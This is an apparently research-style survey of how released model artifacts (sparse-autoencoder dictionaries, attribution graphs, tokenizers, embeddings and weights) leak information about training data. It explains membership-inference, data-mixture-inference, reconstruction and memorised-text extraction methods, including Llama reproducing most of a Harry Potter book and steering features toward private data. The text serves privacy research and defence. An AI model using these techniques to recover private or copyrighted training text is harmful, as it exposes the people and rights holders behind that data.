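A feature's density is the share of tokens that activate it. For the Gemma data-privacy feature it is 0.377%, or about 17,800 of the 4.7 million tokens in the example corpus. If a company published densities computed on private text, readers could estimate the text's composition, such as how much of it dealt with lawsuits or was in Korean.

Single passages are harder to detect. Replacing one 128-token passage can change a feature's density by at most 0.003 percentage points, which hardly matters if the feature is common. But if only one document in the corpus would activate a feature, any density above zero reveals that the document is there.

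Statistics on pairs of features can reveal more. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) distinguishes the dictionary, which is the same for every input, from the feature scores, which show how the dictionary is used across the data. One of the paper's measures is how often two features are active together. If a law firm published this measure for its case files, a high value for the features representing a client's name and bankruptcy could reveal confidential information even if the firm released no text from the files.

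### What the weights can carry

A dictionary with 32,768 features for one layer of Llama 3.1 8B has about 268 million weights, so its size does not rule out memorised text, whereas the size of an eight-leaf decision tree nearly does.

Because of how SAEs are trained, most features are unlikely to depend much on one passage. Google trained each 16,384-feature Gemma dictionary on 4 billion tokens. In the dictionary that contains the data-privacy feature, about 116 features are active per token, so the average feature was active on the order of 28 million times during training, and all of those activations influenced its direction. Rare features are active far less often, so an unusual document, or one that appeared many times, could have more influence on them.

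*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) suggests the same. It assumes that activations are sums of basic components, called atoms, and proves that under certain conditions a dictionary approximately recovers the atoms that are most common in its training text. Larger dictionaries add rarer ones. If the theory holds for real models, a small dictionary mostly reveals what is common in the text, so an attacker looking for rare material should start with the largest dictionaries, which have about a million features in Gemma Scope.

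Chance also affects which features appear. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that training the same SAE twice on the same data can produce different features. An attacker who finds an odd feature therefore cannot assume it came from an odd document. Gemma Scope 2 includes versions of some dictionaries that differ only in the random seed, so researchers can measure how much of the variation is due to chance (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025).

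Failing to find a feature also proves little about the training data. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) lists several possible reasons for an unsuccessful search, including the choice of layer, the limits of the dictionary, the dictionary's training text and the encoder. An auditor who finds no feature for medical records therefore can't conclude that the model was never trained on such records.

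McDougall and colleagues also used real people's messages to train Google's dictionaries for the chat versions of Gemma 3. They took user prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and another open dataset, and had Gemma write the replies. Nobody has shown that the prompts can be recovered from the dictionaries' weights.

If the model is secret, the dictionary's weights are much less useful to an attacker. An SAE takes the model's activations as input, and only someone who can run the model and read its internal activations can get them for a chosen text. The labels and example texts can be read without the model, so most of the risk in publishing a dictionary for a closed model comes from them.

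### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows which features led a model from a prompt to its next token. Golimblevskaia and colleagues give the basic formula for the links between transcoder features in different layers:

*contribution of A to B = activation of A × (decoder direction of A · encoder direction of B)*

The product of the two directions is fixed once training ends, so only the activation depends on the prompt. If A has an activation of 5 and the product is 0.4, A adds 2 to B's score. If the prompt doesn't activate A, A adds nothing. An improved version also accounts for the layers between the two features.

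Neuronpedia lets people make graphs for their own prompts, so the person whose details are most at risk of exposure is whoever the prompt is about. A doctor who investigates a wrong answer about a patient and shares the graph may also share the patient's details. The graph adds little to what a user can learn about the training data, since any memorised passage the model recites is already in the output.

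Deleting the prompt and publishing only the active features may not keep the prompt private. Hoefler, Mueller and Samek (2026), in *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference*, tested a similar idea on an image network. They kept the strongest 5% of an image's activations and trained a decoder to reconstruct the image from them. The reconstructions scored 0.435 on a standard similarity scale where identical images score 1. When the decoder received only the positions of these activations, not their values, the score was still 0.428, compared with 0.142 for random positions. On photographs of faces, the positions alone identified people far more often than chance.

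This image-network result may not carry over to language models. In an image network, the position of an activation partly reflects a position in the picture, and scrambling the positions in blocks lowered the score to 0.295. SAE features have no such spatial layout, but they often have labels. A list of active features labelled with a disease, a town and an employer could identify a patient without any reconstruction of the input.

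Some researchers average the connections between features over a whole dataset to find those that matter in practice. Golimblevskaia and colleagues report that these averages can differ greatly from the connections in the raw weights and are sensitive to the choice of dataset. Averages over private text would therefore carry statistical information about that text.

### The evidence left in the residual

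An SAE discards part of every activation, and that part may contain evidence about the model's training data. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* tested this for fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. The researchers split each activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the discarded residual, then trained a separate detector on each to recognise documents from the fine-tuning data.

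In controlled experiments with Pythia models, detection was weaker when the detector had only the reconstruction, and detectors trained on the residual recovered much of the lost signal. The residual also gave better detection than the reconstruction across ten combinations of model and SAE, from six architecture families. Activation size, document length and the words in the documents did not explain the pattern, and a test with shuffled membership labels didn't explain it either.

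The example with three features suggests how this can happen. The activations (3.5, 4) and (3.18, 4.24) give the same feature scores. If fine-tuning on a document moved its activation from the first to the second, the residual would change from (0.32, −0.24) to zero, but a detector with only the scores would miss the change. An SAE has a limited number of features and uses them for patterns that occur in many texts, so it rarely has one for a trace of a single document.

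Publishing only the feature scores for a set of documents therefore gives readers weaker evidence of membership in the training data than publishing the full activations. That evidence can still identify some documents, and the ranking of the two detectors does not show how many an attacker could identify at a very low false-positive rate. A dictionary also does not protect a model whose weights are public, because anyone can run the model and subtract the dictionary's reconstruction from the activations to get the residual.

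Editing a model's features does not remove the evidence of its training data. A developer can set a feature to zero and pass the edited reconstruction to the next layer, which discards the residual at that point. But anyone with the weights can still read the original activations just before the edit and at other tokens and layers. The edit may stop the model from repeating a document without hiding that the document was in its training data.

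A larger dictionary might capture more of the signal, but *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels et al., 2025) reports that part of the residual contains relatively few features that an SAE has yet to learn, and that SAEs trained on that part perform worse. It is not known whether the evidence of membership lies in that part. It is also unclear whether the pattern holds for pretraining, where each document is a far smaller share of the data.

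### Features for email addresses and chip designs

Some researchers use SAEs to stop models from leaking private data. Frikha, Ar Razi and colleagues (2025), in *PrivacyScalpel*, fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 2 7B on the emails of the bankrupt energy company Enron, then prompted them for the addresses of named people. Their defence has four steps:

1. Find the layer whose activations best show whether a text contains an email address.
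2. Train an SAE on that layer.
3. Run 1,538 Enron passages through the model and find the features that respond most strongly to the addresses.
4. Set those features to zero at the newest token each time the model generates another.

The share of addresses leaked fell from 5.15% to as low as zero, while the models kept more than 99.4% of their usefulness on other tasks. This shows that the chosen features help the models produce email addresses, but not that they store particular ones. The features may respond to any email address, in which case a public label such as "email addresses" would not expose anyone.

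In *CircuitGuard*, Mashnoor, Akyash and colleagues (2025) looked for features tied to confidential chip designs. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 2,000 designs written in hardware description code and marked about 300 of them as proprietary for the experiment. They then compared each feature's average activation on 100 of the marked designs with its average on 100 designs held out of training. The difference exceeded a set threshold for 275 features, which they called "memorization-critical". Suppressing these features reduced the similarity between the model's output and the proprietary designs by up to 80%.

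The name may overstate what the features represent. Many of the marked designs were specialised, such as cryptographic circuits. Unless the held-out designs had the same mix, a feature could pass the test because it responds to cryptography, even if the model memorised nothing. Suppression also carried over to other categories of circuit with 78% to 85% effectiveness, which is easier to explain if the features represent general ways of writing hardware code. All the designs came from open sources, so Llama may have seen some of the held-out ones during pretraining.

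A public label for such a feature would help an attacker more if they could not find the feature without it. Anyone with the model and a few hundred public emails can find the features for email addresses, so a label saves only a little work. But Mashnoor and colleagues' method needs the secret designs as input. If those designs really were secret, a published list of the 275 features would give outsiders something they could not compute themselves and confirm that the model had trained on such designs.

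An attacker could then strengthen the features instead of suppressing them. Frikha and colleagues also tested a defence that steers the model away from private data by adding a multiple of a fixed direction to the feature scores. Reversing the sign would steer the model towards that data. The model might then give out more real addresses or just invent plausible ones, and an attacker who could not check them would have trouble telling the difference.

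Publishing feature labels does not make suppressing those features a stronger defence. A company that runs its model as a service can suppress them without telling anyone, and if it releases the weights, users can leave the suppression out. The labels do help outside researchers test whether the defence works.

Developers can also use SAEs to help hide what they trained a model on. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) introduces a tool that uses SAE features to paraphrase training texts while preserving their meaning and usefulness for training. Leading membership tests became less accurate on models fine-tuned on the paraphrases, although some leakage remained in certain settings. Such paraphrasing could weaken a novelist's evidence that a developer used her book.

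### Could someone recover text from a dictionary?

There appears to be no published attack that recovers training text from a released dictionary's weights, nor a membership test aimed at the text that trained an SAE. That is weak evidence of safety, because researchers have put far more effort into attacking models than dictionaries. A useful test would have to separate the SAE's training text from the model's, and could work like this:

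1. Choose a model that did not train on any of the test documents.
2. Train many SAEs on its activations, each with a random half of the test documents in its training text and with several random seeds.
3. For each document, measure how well an SAE reconstructs its activations, and compare the SAEs that trained on it with those that did not.
4. Report the share of members identified at a very low false-positive rate, with separate figures for unusual documents and for documents that appeared many times.

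Since the model never saw the documents, any success in this test would come from the dictionary. A second experiment could measure what a released dictionary adds to an attack on the model's own training data. It would run the best available attack using the weights, with and without the released dictionary. Anyone with the weights can train an SAE on public text, so a fair comparison would give the attacker such an SAE in both runs.

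Recovering text without a candidate document would be harder. An attacker could search for the text that most strongly activates a rare feature and hope that it resembles a training document. But the search might produce text that activates the feature strongly but that nobody ever wrote. To rule this out, researchers would need to run the same search on SAEs trained without the document and show that the results resembled it less.

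Levi and Dagan prove a reduction from membership inference to reconstruction that does not depend on the kind of learner, so in principle it could apply to an SAE. The reduction requires a membership test that rarely flags non-members. The test may also use the true parameters of the process that generated the data, which a real attacker would have to estimate. The first step is therefore to find out whether any membership test works on a dictionary.

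## What do tokenizers and embeddings reveal about the mix of pretraining data?

Companies that keep a language model's weights secret often publish its tokenizer so that customers can count the tokens they will pay for. The tokenizer reflects how often fragments of text occurred in the developer's data, so outsiders can use it to infer the mix of that data, even though it contains no passages of text. Embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the model, are available only when the weights are. They give hints about which tokens appeared during the model's training.

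### How merge order records frequencies

Most language models use byte-pair encoding (BPE). The training program splits a large sample of text into words and the words into bytes, which are the first tokens. An unaccented letter is one byte. The program then repeats three steps:

1. Count every pair of neighbouring tokens.
2. Join the most frequent pair into a new token wherever it occurs.
3. Add the new token to the vocabulary, and the merge to an ordered list.

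Tokenizer training stops merging pairs of tokens when the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, about 200,000 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The tokenizer normally applies the merges in the same order to split new text, so developers usually publish the ordered list. Each entry shows that a pair was at least as common as any other at that point in training. Merge number 52 in GPT-4o's list joins a semicolon to a line break. In *Data Mixture Inference*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) read this as a sign that the tokenizer's training data contained a lot of program code.

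Suppose a tokenizer's training data contains only English and Spanish, with *a* the unknown share of English. An outsider counts how often three pairs occur in samples of each language. The figures are invented.

| Pair | Per 10,000 letters of English | Per 10,000 letters of Spanish | In the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| d + e | 10 | 30 | 30 − 20*a* |
| t + h | 30 | 0 | 30*a* |
| q + u | 2 | 12 | 12 − 10*a* |

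The published merge list follows the order of the table. Because "de" came before "th", 30 − 20*a* is at least 30*a*, so English makes up at most 60% of the data. Because "th" came before "qu", 30*a* is at least 12 − 10*a*, so English makes up at least 30%. Thousands of further merges would narrow this range. The outsider generally has to recount after every merge, because merging one pair changes the counts of others. That isn't necessary here because these three pairs share no letters.

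### Solving for the mix

Hayase and colleagues extended this reasoning to more than a hundred categories of text. Let αᵢ be the share of category *i*, and let *c*ᵢ(*p*, *t*) be how often pair *p* occurs in a sample of that category just before merge *t*. If the tokenizer chose pair *m*ₜ at that point, then for every other pair *p*

Σᵢ αᵢ *c*ᵢ(*m*ₜ, *t*) ≥ Σᵢ αᵢ *c*ᵢ(*p*, *t*)

The outsider's samples are not the developer's actual text, so some of these inequalities may contradict each other. The method adds two allowances to the left side of each inequality, one for the merge and one for the competing pair, and looks for the shares that minimize the total of all allowances. Standard software can solve this type of problem, called a linear program. Even a shortened version can have tens of billions of inequalities, so the method starts with equal shares, adds only the inequalities that its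 current answer violates, and solves again until no violations are left. This can take up to a day for a commercial tokenizer.

To test the method, the researchers trained 100 tokenizers for each type of mix, using known, random proportions. The table converts their results into a typical error per category, in percentage points.

| Mix | Linear program | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 natural languages | 0.015 | 12 |
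| 112 natural languages | 0.014 | 1.2 |
| 10 programming languages | 0.07 | 12 |
| Web pages, books, Wikipedia, academic papers and code | 1.3 | 20 |
| 10 natural languages, with samples from a different source | 1.7 | 12 |

Books and web pages in English share most of their vocabulary, so the method separates them less well than it separates languages. In the last row, the researchers trained the tokenizers on web pages but counted pairs in Wikipedia, and the error grew about a hundredfold. That test is closest to a real attack, because outsiders have no sample of a company's own data.

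In *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) retested the linear program on equal mixes of four languages and of four kinds of text. The program overestimated the shares of English, French and web pages. Their method estimates each token's share from its position in the vocabulary, using tokenizers whose training data is known, then adds up the shares by category. On SmolLM, a small model with public training data, this reduced the average relative error for the mix from 9.1% to about 6%.

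They report a similar error, 5.7%, for single tokens. But the method predicts the logarithm of each token's share, and if the 5.7% is an error in that logarithm, the estimate for a token with a share of one in 100,000 would typically be off by a factor of almost two.

### Estimates for commercial tokenizers

Hayase and colleagues applied the linear program to tokenizers from several companies. The English column includes books, and some rows don't add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.

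| Tokenizer | Code | English | Of which books | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1% | 99% | 15% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 63% | 34% | 7% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 33% | 28% | 7% | 39% |
| Claude 1 and 2 | 58% | 39% | 17% | 4% |
| Llama 1 and 2 | 19% | 49% | 23% | 32% |
| Gemma | 26% | 46% | 13% | 28% |
| Mistral NeMo | 18% | 35% | 10% | 47% |

These findings broadly fit what the companies have disclosed. OpenAI filtered GPT-2's data to keep only English, and when it announced GPT-4o, it said the model was better at other languages. Anthropic made a new tokenizer for Claude 3 and advertised the model as more capable in languages other than English.

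The book estimates are less certain. OpenAI built GPT-2's dataset from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and did not deliberately include books. The 15% estimate could mean that many of those pages contained books, or that the method mistook other text for books.

Meta reported that about 82% of the first Llama model's training data came from web crawls and 4.5% from books. Hayase and colleagues estimate that the tokenizer's training data was 11% web crawls and 23% books. The 71-point gap in the web share is far larger than the estimation errors in their tests, and they suspect that Meta trained the tokenizer on a different mix of data from the model.

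### A tokenizer's data need not match the model's

*Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (Tong, Du and colleagues, 2025) lists Meta, Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and DeepSeek as companies that trained tokenizers on their models' pretraining data. Llama's tokenizer could have been trained on its pretraining data even if the estimates are right, because a developer can use the same sources in different proportions for the tokenizer and for pretraining.

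Companies also reuse tokenizers. Llama 3's tokenizer copies 100,000 merges from GPT-3.5's and adds 27,744 of its own, so most of it reflects OpenAI's data rather than Meta's. OpenAI has used GPT-4o's vocabulary for o1, o3 and GPT-5, although it probably changed the training data between models. Fine-tuned models usually keep the original tokenizer, so estimating the mix of their fine-tuning data requires other methods.

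### Could a tokenizer show that one website was in the data?

Tong and colleagues also used tokenizers for membership inference, but on whole websites instead of single records. They took 4,133 websites with an average of about 400 pages each and trained tokenizers on a random half of them. To test a website, the attacker trains 96 tokenizers, some with the website and some without, and checks whether the target tokenizer contains the tokens that appear only when the website is included. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, the attack reached an AUC of 0.771.

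Rare tokens provide the evidence that a developer included a particular website. Suppose a string needs 1,000 occurrences to enter the vocabulary, and it appears 200 times on one website and 900 times in the rest of the data. It becomes a token only if the developer included that website. In *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026) gave such tokens more weight and raised the AUC to 0.875 with at most 20 comparison tokenizers. Their attack identified 37% of the included websites while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. Both attacks assume that the attacker has other text from the same source as the developer's data.

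According to *Train It and Forget It* (2025), a tokenizer can run without its merge list, so a developer could keep the list private. The developer would also have to renumber the tokens, because Hayase and colleagues point out that anyone can rebuild the merges from a vocabulary in its original order. These steps would hide the merge order, which reveals the data mix, but they wouldn't stop Jain and colleagues' attack, which tests whether a particular website was included. Merge order was no better than guessing for that test, and when they randomised it, their attack still had an AUC of 0.71. Deleting rare tokens worked better as a defence, but the AUC fell to 0.59 only after they had removed about 115,000 tokens.

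### Tokens that a model barely learned

A vocabulary can contain strings that seldom or never appear in the model's training data, for example because the developer cleaned the data after building the tokenizer. Researchers call these under-trained tokens, or glitch tokens when they cause strange output. Their presence in the vocabulary shows that they were common in the tokenizer's data, and the model's difficulties suggest that it got little useful training on them.

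GPT-4o's vocabulary has more than 1,600 Chinese tokens longer than two characters. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a panel of experts classified 773 of them, or 46.6%, as polluted. Of these, 459 came from online gambling and 219 from adult content. GPT-4's vocabulary had no polluted tokens. When asked to repeat the polluted tokens, GPT-4o repeated only 54% of them, compared with 96% of normal Chinese tokens. GPT-4 Turbo, which uses GPT-4's vocabulary and splits the same phrases into more familiar pieces, repeated all of them.

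The 46.6% is a share of vocabulary entries, not of text. Spam repeats the same phrases word for word, so a modest amount can create many long tokens. Hayase and colleagues estimate that Chinese made up only 0.8% of the tokenizer's training data. Spam also turns up on ordinary pages, such as a Chinese news page in a public web dataset where Zhang, Wang and colleagues found one gambling phrase 67 times, mostly at the top and bottom.

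They also estimated that about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese data came from pages related to a Japanese adult-film actress whose name is a single token. When they mixed such pages into a public dataset at that rate and trained a tokenizer, her name became token 181,497, close to its position of 185,946 in GPT-4o's tokenizer. This shows that a 0.5% share could produce the token, but other mixes might too, and they describe the figure as speculation.

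The paper also claims that her name appears about 2.6 times as often as a common Chinese greeting, which is probably wrong. The greeting is token 188,633, so by the paper's own method the two should be almost equally frequent. The formula also multiplies frequency by length, which alone gives a factor of 2.5 because the name has five characters and the greeting has two.

### Reading the embeddings of gpt-oss

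In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Their tokenizer extends GPT-4o's, so they share nearly all their tokens with the closed model GPT-5. In September, an independent researcher used the open weights to find tokens worth testing on GPT-5.

The researcher first looked at the norm of each token's embedding, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. About 936 tokens formed a separate cluster with norms of around 2, while the highest norms were above 200. The cluster contained placeholders reserved for special purposes, single bytes that rarely or never occur alone in text, and one odd sequence of bytes. It therefore shows what an embedding looks like when the model has not trained on its token, but not which topics OpenAI left out.

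The researcher thought weight decay had shrunk these embeddings. Weight decay multiplies weights by a number slightly below 1 at every training step, so an unused embedding that starts with norm *n* would have norm *n*(1 − ηλ)^*T* after *T* steps, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay strength. Anyone who knew the other values could calculate how many steps OpenAI trained the model for, but OpenAI has not disclosed them.

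The cluster could have formed without weight decay, which developers often don't apply to embeddings. Each embedding has 2,880 numbers, so random starting values with a standard deviation of 0.037 would already give a norm of about 2. Under either explanation, the model wasn't trained on these tokens.

This reasoning works only if the model has separate matrices for reading tokens and for predicting them, because training adjusts the prediction matrix even for tokens that never appear. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists a combined 1.16 billion parameters for these two functions. Two matrices, each with 2,880 numbers for each of 201,088 tokens, would have 1.158 billion parameters in total, so the model must use separate matrices.

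High norms are harder to interpret. The English word "The" had a norm of 233, and a Chinese phrase typical of adult websites, roughly "only fine things here", had 212. The phrase can't be nearly as common as "The", so norm is not a direct measure of frequency. It also depends on the training method and on how the model uses the token. This problem doesn't affect the next step, because the researcher needed norms only to choose candidates.

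### What GPT-5 recognised

The researcher took the Chinese tokens with the highest norms and asked GPT-5, two smaller versions of it and both gpt-oss models to translate each one into English and name the language. Each model had four attempts per token. Claude 4, which has a different tokenizer, always answered correctly, so the phrases were not inherently hard to translate. Of the 49 tokens in the published results, GPT-5 got 18 right every time and 19 wrong every time. All five models recognised some phrases in at least half of their attempts, including one meaning roughly "watch explicit videos for free".

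A model receives a token as a number, without the characters in it, so a model that translates the token reliably must have learned its meaning from text that contained it. OpenAI therefore very likely trained these models on phrases that adult websites use.

The test does not show that the websites themselves were in the data. The phrases could have come from GitHub, a site for sharing code, where some repositories contain spam and others list phrases for content moderators to block. Phrases with more GitHub search results tended to get more correct answers, with a rank correlation of 0.45. That fits GitHub as the source, but phrases that are common on GitHub may be common elsewhere too. The phrases could also have come from spam on ordinary pages, like the news page.

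The phrases the models failed to recognise may well have been in their training data, although the researcher concluded that they probably were not. An embedding with a norm near 200 looks nothing like embeddings untouched by training, which suggests that the model did train on the token. Zhang, Wang and colleagues offer a better explanation for the failures, that the phrases occurred mainly in strings of other spam, from which a model learns little about their meaning. Partial learning could also explain why GPT-5 answered with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people" when the researcher asked it to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population".

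The open weights added little to what outsiders could already learn. The vocabulary was public, the expert panel had already read through its long Chinese tokens, and anyone with access to GPT-5 could run the translation test. The embeddings mainly saved the work of searching for candidate tokens.

### What OpenAI had disclosed

OpenAI's model card describes the pretraining data in three sentences, as trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge, a cutoff of June 2024, and filtering for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. The adult phrases do not contradict this description, because OpenAI does not say that it removed all adult content or spam, and a filter that removed most adult pages could still miss blocklists and spam on ordinary pages.

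The tokenizer estimates are much more detailed than the card, but they describe the data used to build GPT-4o's vocabulary, so we can't use them to estimate how much code or non-English text OpenAI used for gpt-oss.

### Who is exposed?

This leakage mostly exposes the developer. Finding a good data mix takes many expensive experiments, and competitors can infer a rough version of the mix from the tokenizer file that the developer publishes for billing. Customers can also tell from spam in the vocabulary that the developer did not clean the tokenizer's data well. Outsiders can see from the same evidence which languages a company neglected, and website owners may get a first indication that a company used their pages.

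Tokenizers seldom expose private people, because a string has to be very common to become one of 200,000 tokens in a vocabulary built from web text. Tong and colleagues mention an exception, a Reddit username that is a token in OpenAI's vocabularies. The token shows that the name occurred often in the data, but not what the person wrote, and the username was already public. The risk would be greater if a hospital trained a tokenizer on its own notes and published it, because a patient's surname might be common enough in a small private collection to become a token.

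## Can individual records be recovered or recognised from a neural network's weights and activations?

A network's weights are computed from the training records themselves, whereas a tokenizer reflects only how common strings are. Each training step calculates how small changes to the weights would affect the error on some records, then adjusts the weights to reduce that error. The finished weights are the starting values plus all these adjustments, so they could contain a good deal of the data. Researchers have recovered records by solving equations for them and by getting language models to reproduce training text. Others have used a model's internals for membership inference, which tests whether a given record was in the training data.

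### Solving for the training images

Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, recovered recognisable images from the weights of small classifiers. They used a theorem about networks that sort records into two classes. If training gets every record right and then continues for long enough, the weights θ approach, apart from their overall scale, a point where

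θ = Σᵢ λᵢ *y*ᵢ ∇Φ(θ; *x*ᵢ)

Here *x*ᵢ is a training record, *y*ᵢ is its class (1 or −1), Φ is the network's output, and ∇Φ is its gradient with respect to the weights. The λᵢ are unknown non-negative numbers. They are zero for all records except those closest to the decision boundary, so only those records can be recovered.

A linear classifier with two weights is the simplest case. Its output is *w* · *x*, whose gradient with respect to *w* is *x*, so the trained weights are a weighted sum of training records. Suppose (1, 0) and (3, 2) belong to class 1 and (0, −1) to class −1. Training leads to weights proportional to 1 × (1, 0) − 1 × (0, −1) = (1, 1). The record (3, 2) has no effect because it is far from the boundary. Nobody could recover the other two records from (1, 1), because two weights give only two equations, which many pairs of records satisfy.

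A neural network gives an attacker many more equations. One of Haim and colleagues' classifiers had about 4.07 million weights, while its 500 training images contained 1.54 million pixel values. Their method searches for images that explain the weights:

1. Start with 1,000 images of random noise, half of them assigned to each class.
2. Compute the weighted sum of their gradients and compare it with the real weights.
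3. Adjust the images and the λs to reduce the difference, with penalties for negative λs and impossible pixel values.
4. Repeat 100,000 times.

The researchers ran this search 100 times with different settings, which gave 100,000 candidate images per classifier. Dozens closely resembled training images, with some noise. But they found the best candidates by comparing them with the real training set, which an attacker doesn't have. An attacker could probably pick out a truck or a horse by eye, but it would be much harder to pick out a real row of medical measurements.

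The classifiers also made reconstruction easier. They were simple networks trained for a million passes over 500 images, starting from unusually small weights in the first layer. Reconstruction got worse with shorter training, ordinary starting weights or more images. Haim and colleagues found convolutional networks, a common type for image recognition, more difficult and left them for future work.

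### From 500 images to trillions of tokens

*Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (2023) extended the method to classifiers with more than two classes and to other ways of measuring error. According to *ImpMIA* (2025), such attacks still work only on training sets of up to a few thousand records, and mostly on simple networks.

*A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)* (2025) suggests a reason. In its experiments, reconstruction began to work when the last layer had more parameters than there were values in the whole training set. For the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, the last layer would need about 154 million parameters, but in a standard small image network it has about 5,000.

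Having more equations than unknowns doesn't guarantee a single answer either. *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025) calls any collection of inputs that satisfies the equations a "KKT set", and the real training set is only one such collection. Haim and colleagues say it is not entirely clear why their search ends at real images.

*Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026) reconstructs training data from the change in a network's weights during training. An outsider can calculate that change only if the starting weights are public too, as they often are for fine-tuned models.

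No method could recover the whole training set of a large language model. Meta trained Llama 3.1 70B on about 15 trillion tokens. At 16 bits each, its 70 billion weights hold about 1.1 trillion bits, or less than a tenth of a bit per token. The model can therefore store only a small part of its training text word for word.

### From token probabilities to the risk of a copy

A language model gives a probability for every possible next token. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, used these probabilities to measure which passages a model has memorised. They gave the model 50 tokens from a book and multiplied the probabilities of the next 50 tokens in the real text:

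*p* = Pr(token 51 | tokens 1–50) × Pr(token 52 | tokens 1–51) × … × Pr(token 100 | tokens 1–99)

If each of the 50 tokens has a probability of 90%, *p* is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so the model would reproduce the passage word for word about once in 200 attempts. At 99% per token, *p* would be 61%. At 50%, it would be about one in a quadrillion.

This measure comes from *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024), which also covers repeated attempts. The chance of at least one exact copy in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 0.5%, 200 attempts give about a 63% chance.

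Anyone with the weights can calculate *p* by running the model once over the passage, without generating any text. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if *p* was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token.

### Which models and books

Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers used for training. In each book, they tested a new passage starting about every ten characters. The table shows how much of a book lies in passages that a model would reproduce with at least the given probability.

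| Model | Book | *p* ≥ 1% | *p* ≥ 10% | *p* ≥ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

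Most models had memorised little of most books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3, but almost all of George Orwell's *1984*. An individual author can therefore learn very little from an average rate. The developer's training choices also matter. At the 0.1% threshold, about 49% of *The Alchemist* could be extracted from Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 6% from Qwen 2.5 72B and 4% from DeepSeek V1 67B, two models of about the same size.

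A low extraction rate can also result from a short prompt. About 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* could be extracted from Llama 3.1 70B with 50 tokens of context, and nearly 80% with 800 tokens.

To check whether predictable prose could explain their results, Cooper and colleagues ran the same test on books published after the Llama models were trained. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage had a probability above one in a quadrillion. They also tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model not trained on whole copyrighted books. From one Books3 title, it reproduced only famous quotations that are widespread on the web, so a memorised quotation is poor evidence that a developer used a particular book.

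These tests give the model real text from the book for every passage, so high coverage doesn't mean someone could extract the whole book. But Llama 3.1 70B did generate nearly the entire *Harry Potter* book from its first few words. The researchers' code added a chapter heading whenever the model was about to stop at the end of a chapter. The output scored 0.992 for similarity to the original, where 1 is a perfect match.

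### Near-copies and passages that never appear

An exact-match test misses a copy with one changed comma. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds up the probabilities of continuations within five token edits of the original. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B had a 14% chance of producing an exact copy and at least a 72% chance of producing a near-copy.

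In the same test on OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, 1.42% of 10,000 Wikipedia passages were extractable when only exact copies counted, and 2.57% when near-copies counted too. Larger models had many more extractable passages. For *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 2 7B had 240 and Llama 2 70B had 4,324.

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) examines how likely a model must be to generate a passage before that likelihood is evidence of memorisation. The usual tests are too lenient for short passages. In OLMo 2, 24% of the apparent ten-token extractions from Wikipedia were false positives. The 0.1% threshold is far stricter than necessary for 50-token passages from books. Comparisons with text outside the training data put the right threshold for Llama 3.1 70B between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, depending on the book.

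If a model has a 10⁻²¹ probability of generating a passage, someone sampling a million continuations per second would wait about 30 million years on average for one copy. With the weights, a rights holder can calculate that probability and show that the model memorised the passage, even though no user would ever see the model produce it.

Models rarely reproduce long passages from their training data in response to ordinary prompts. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) generated ten continuations per prompt and looked for stretches of at least 50 tokens from the training data. At least one such stretch appeared for 3% to 7% of generic prompts, and for 21% to 36% of prompts that began with training text. With the latter prompts, the model reproduced the true continuation only 1% to 2% of the time, and most matches came from other documents.

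Without a prompt, the models mostly reproduced text that occurs many times in the training data, such as software licences and standard notices. This suggests that a private letter that appears once is much less likely to be reproduced than a bestseller, though these experiments did not measure the risk for private letters.

### Extraction through a text-only service

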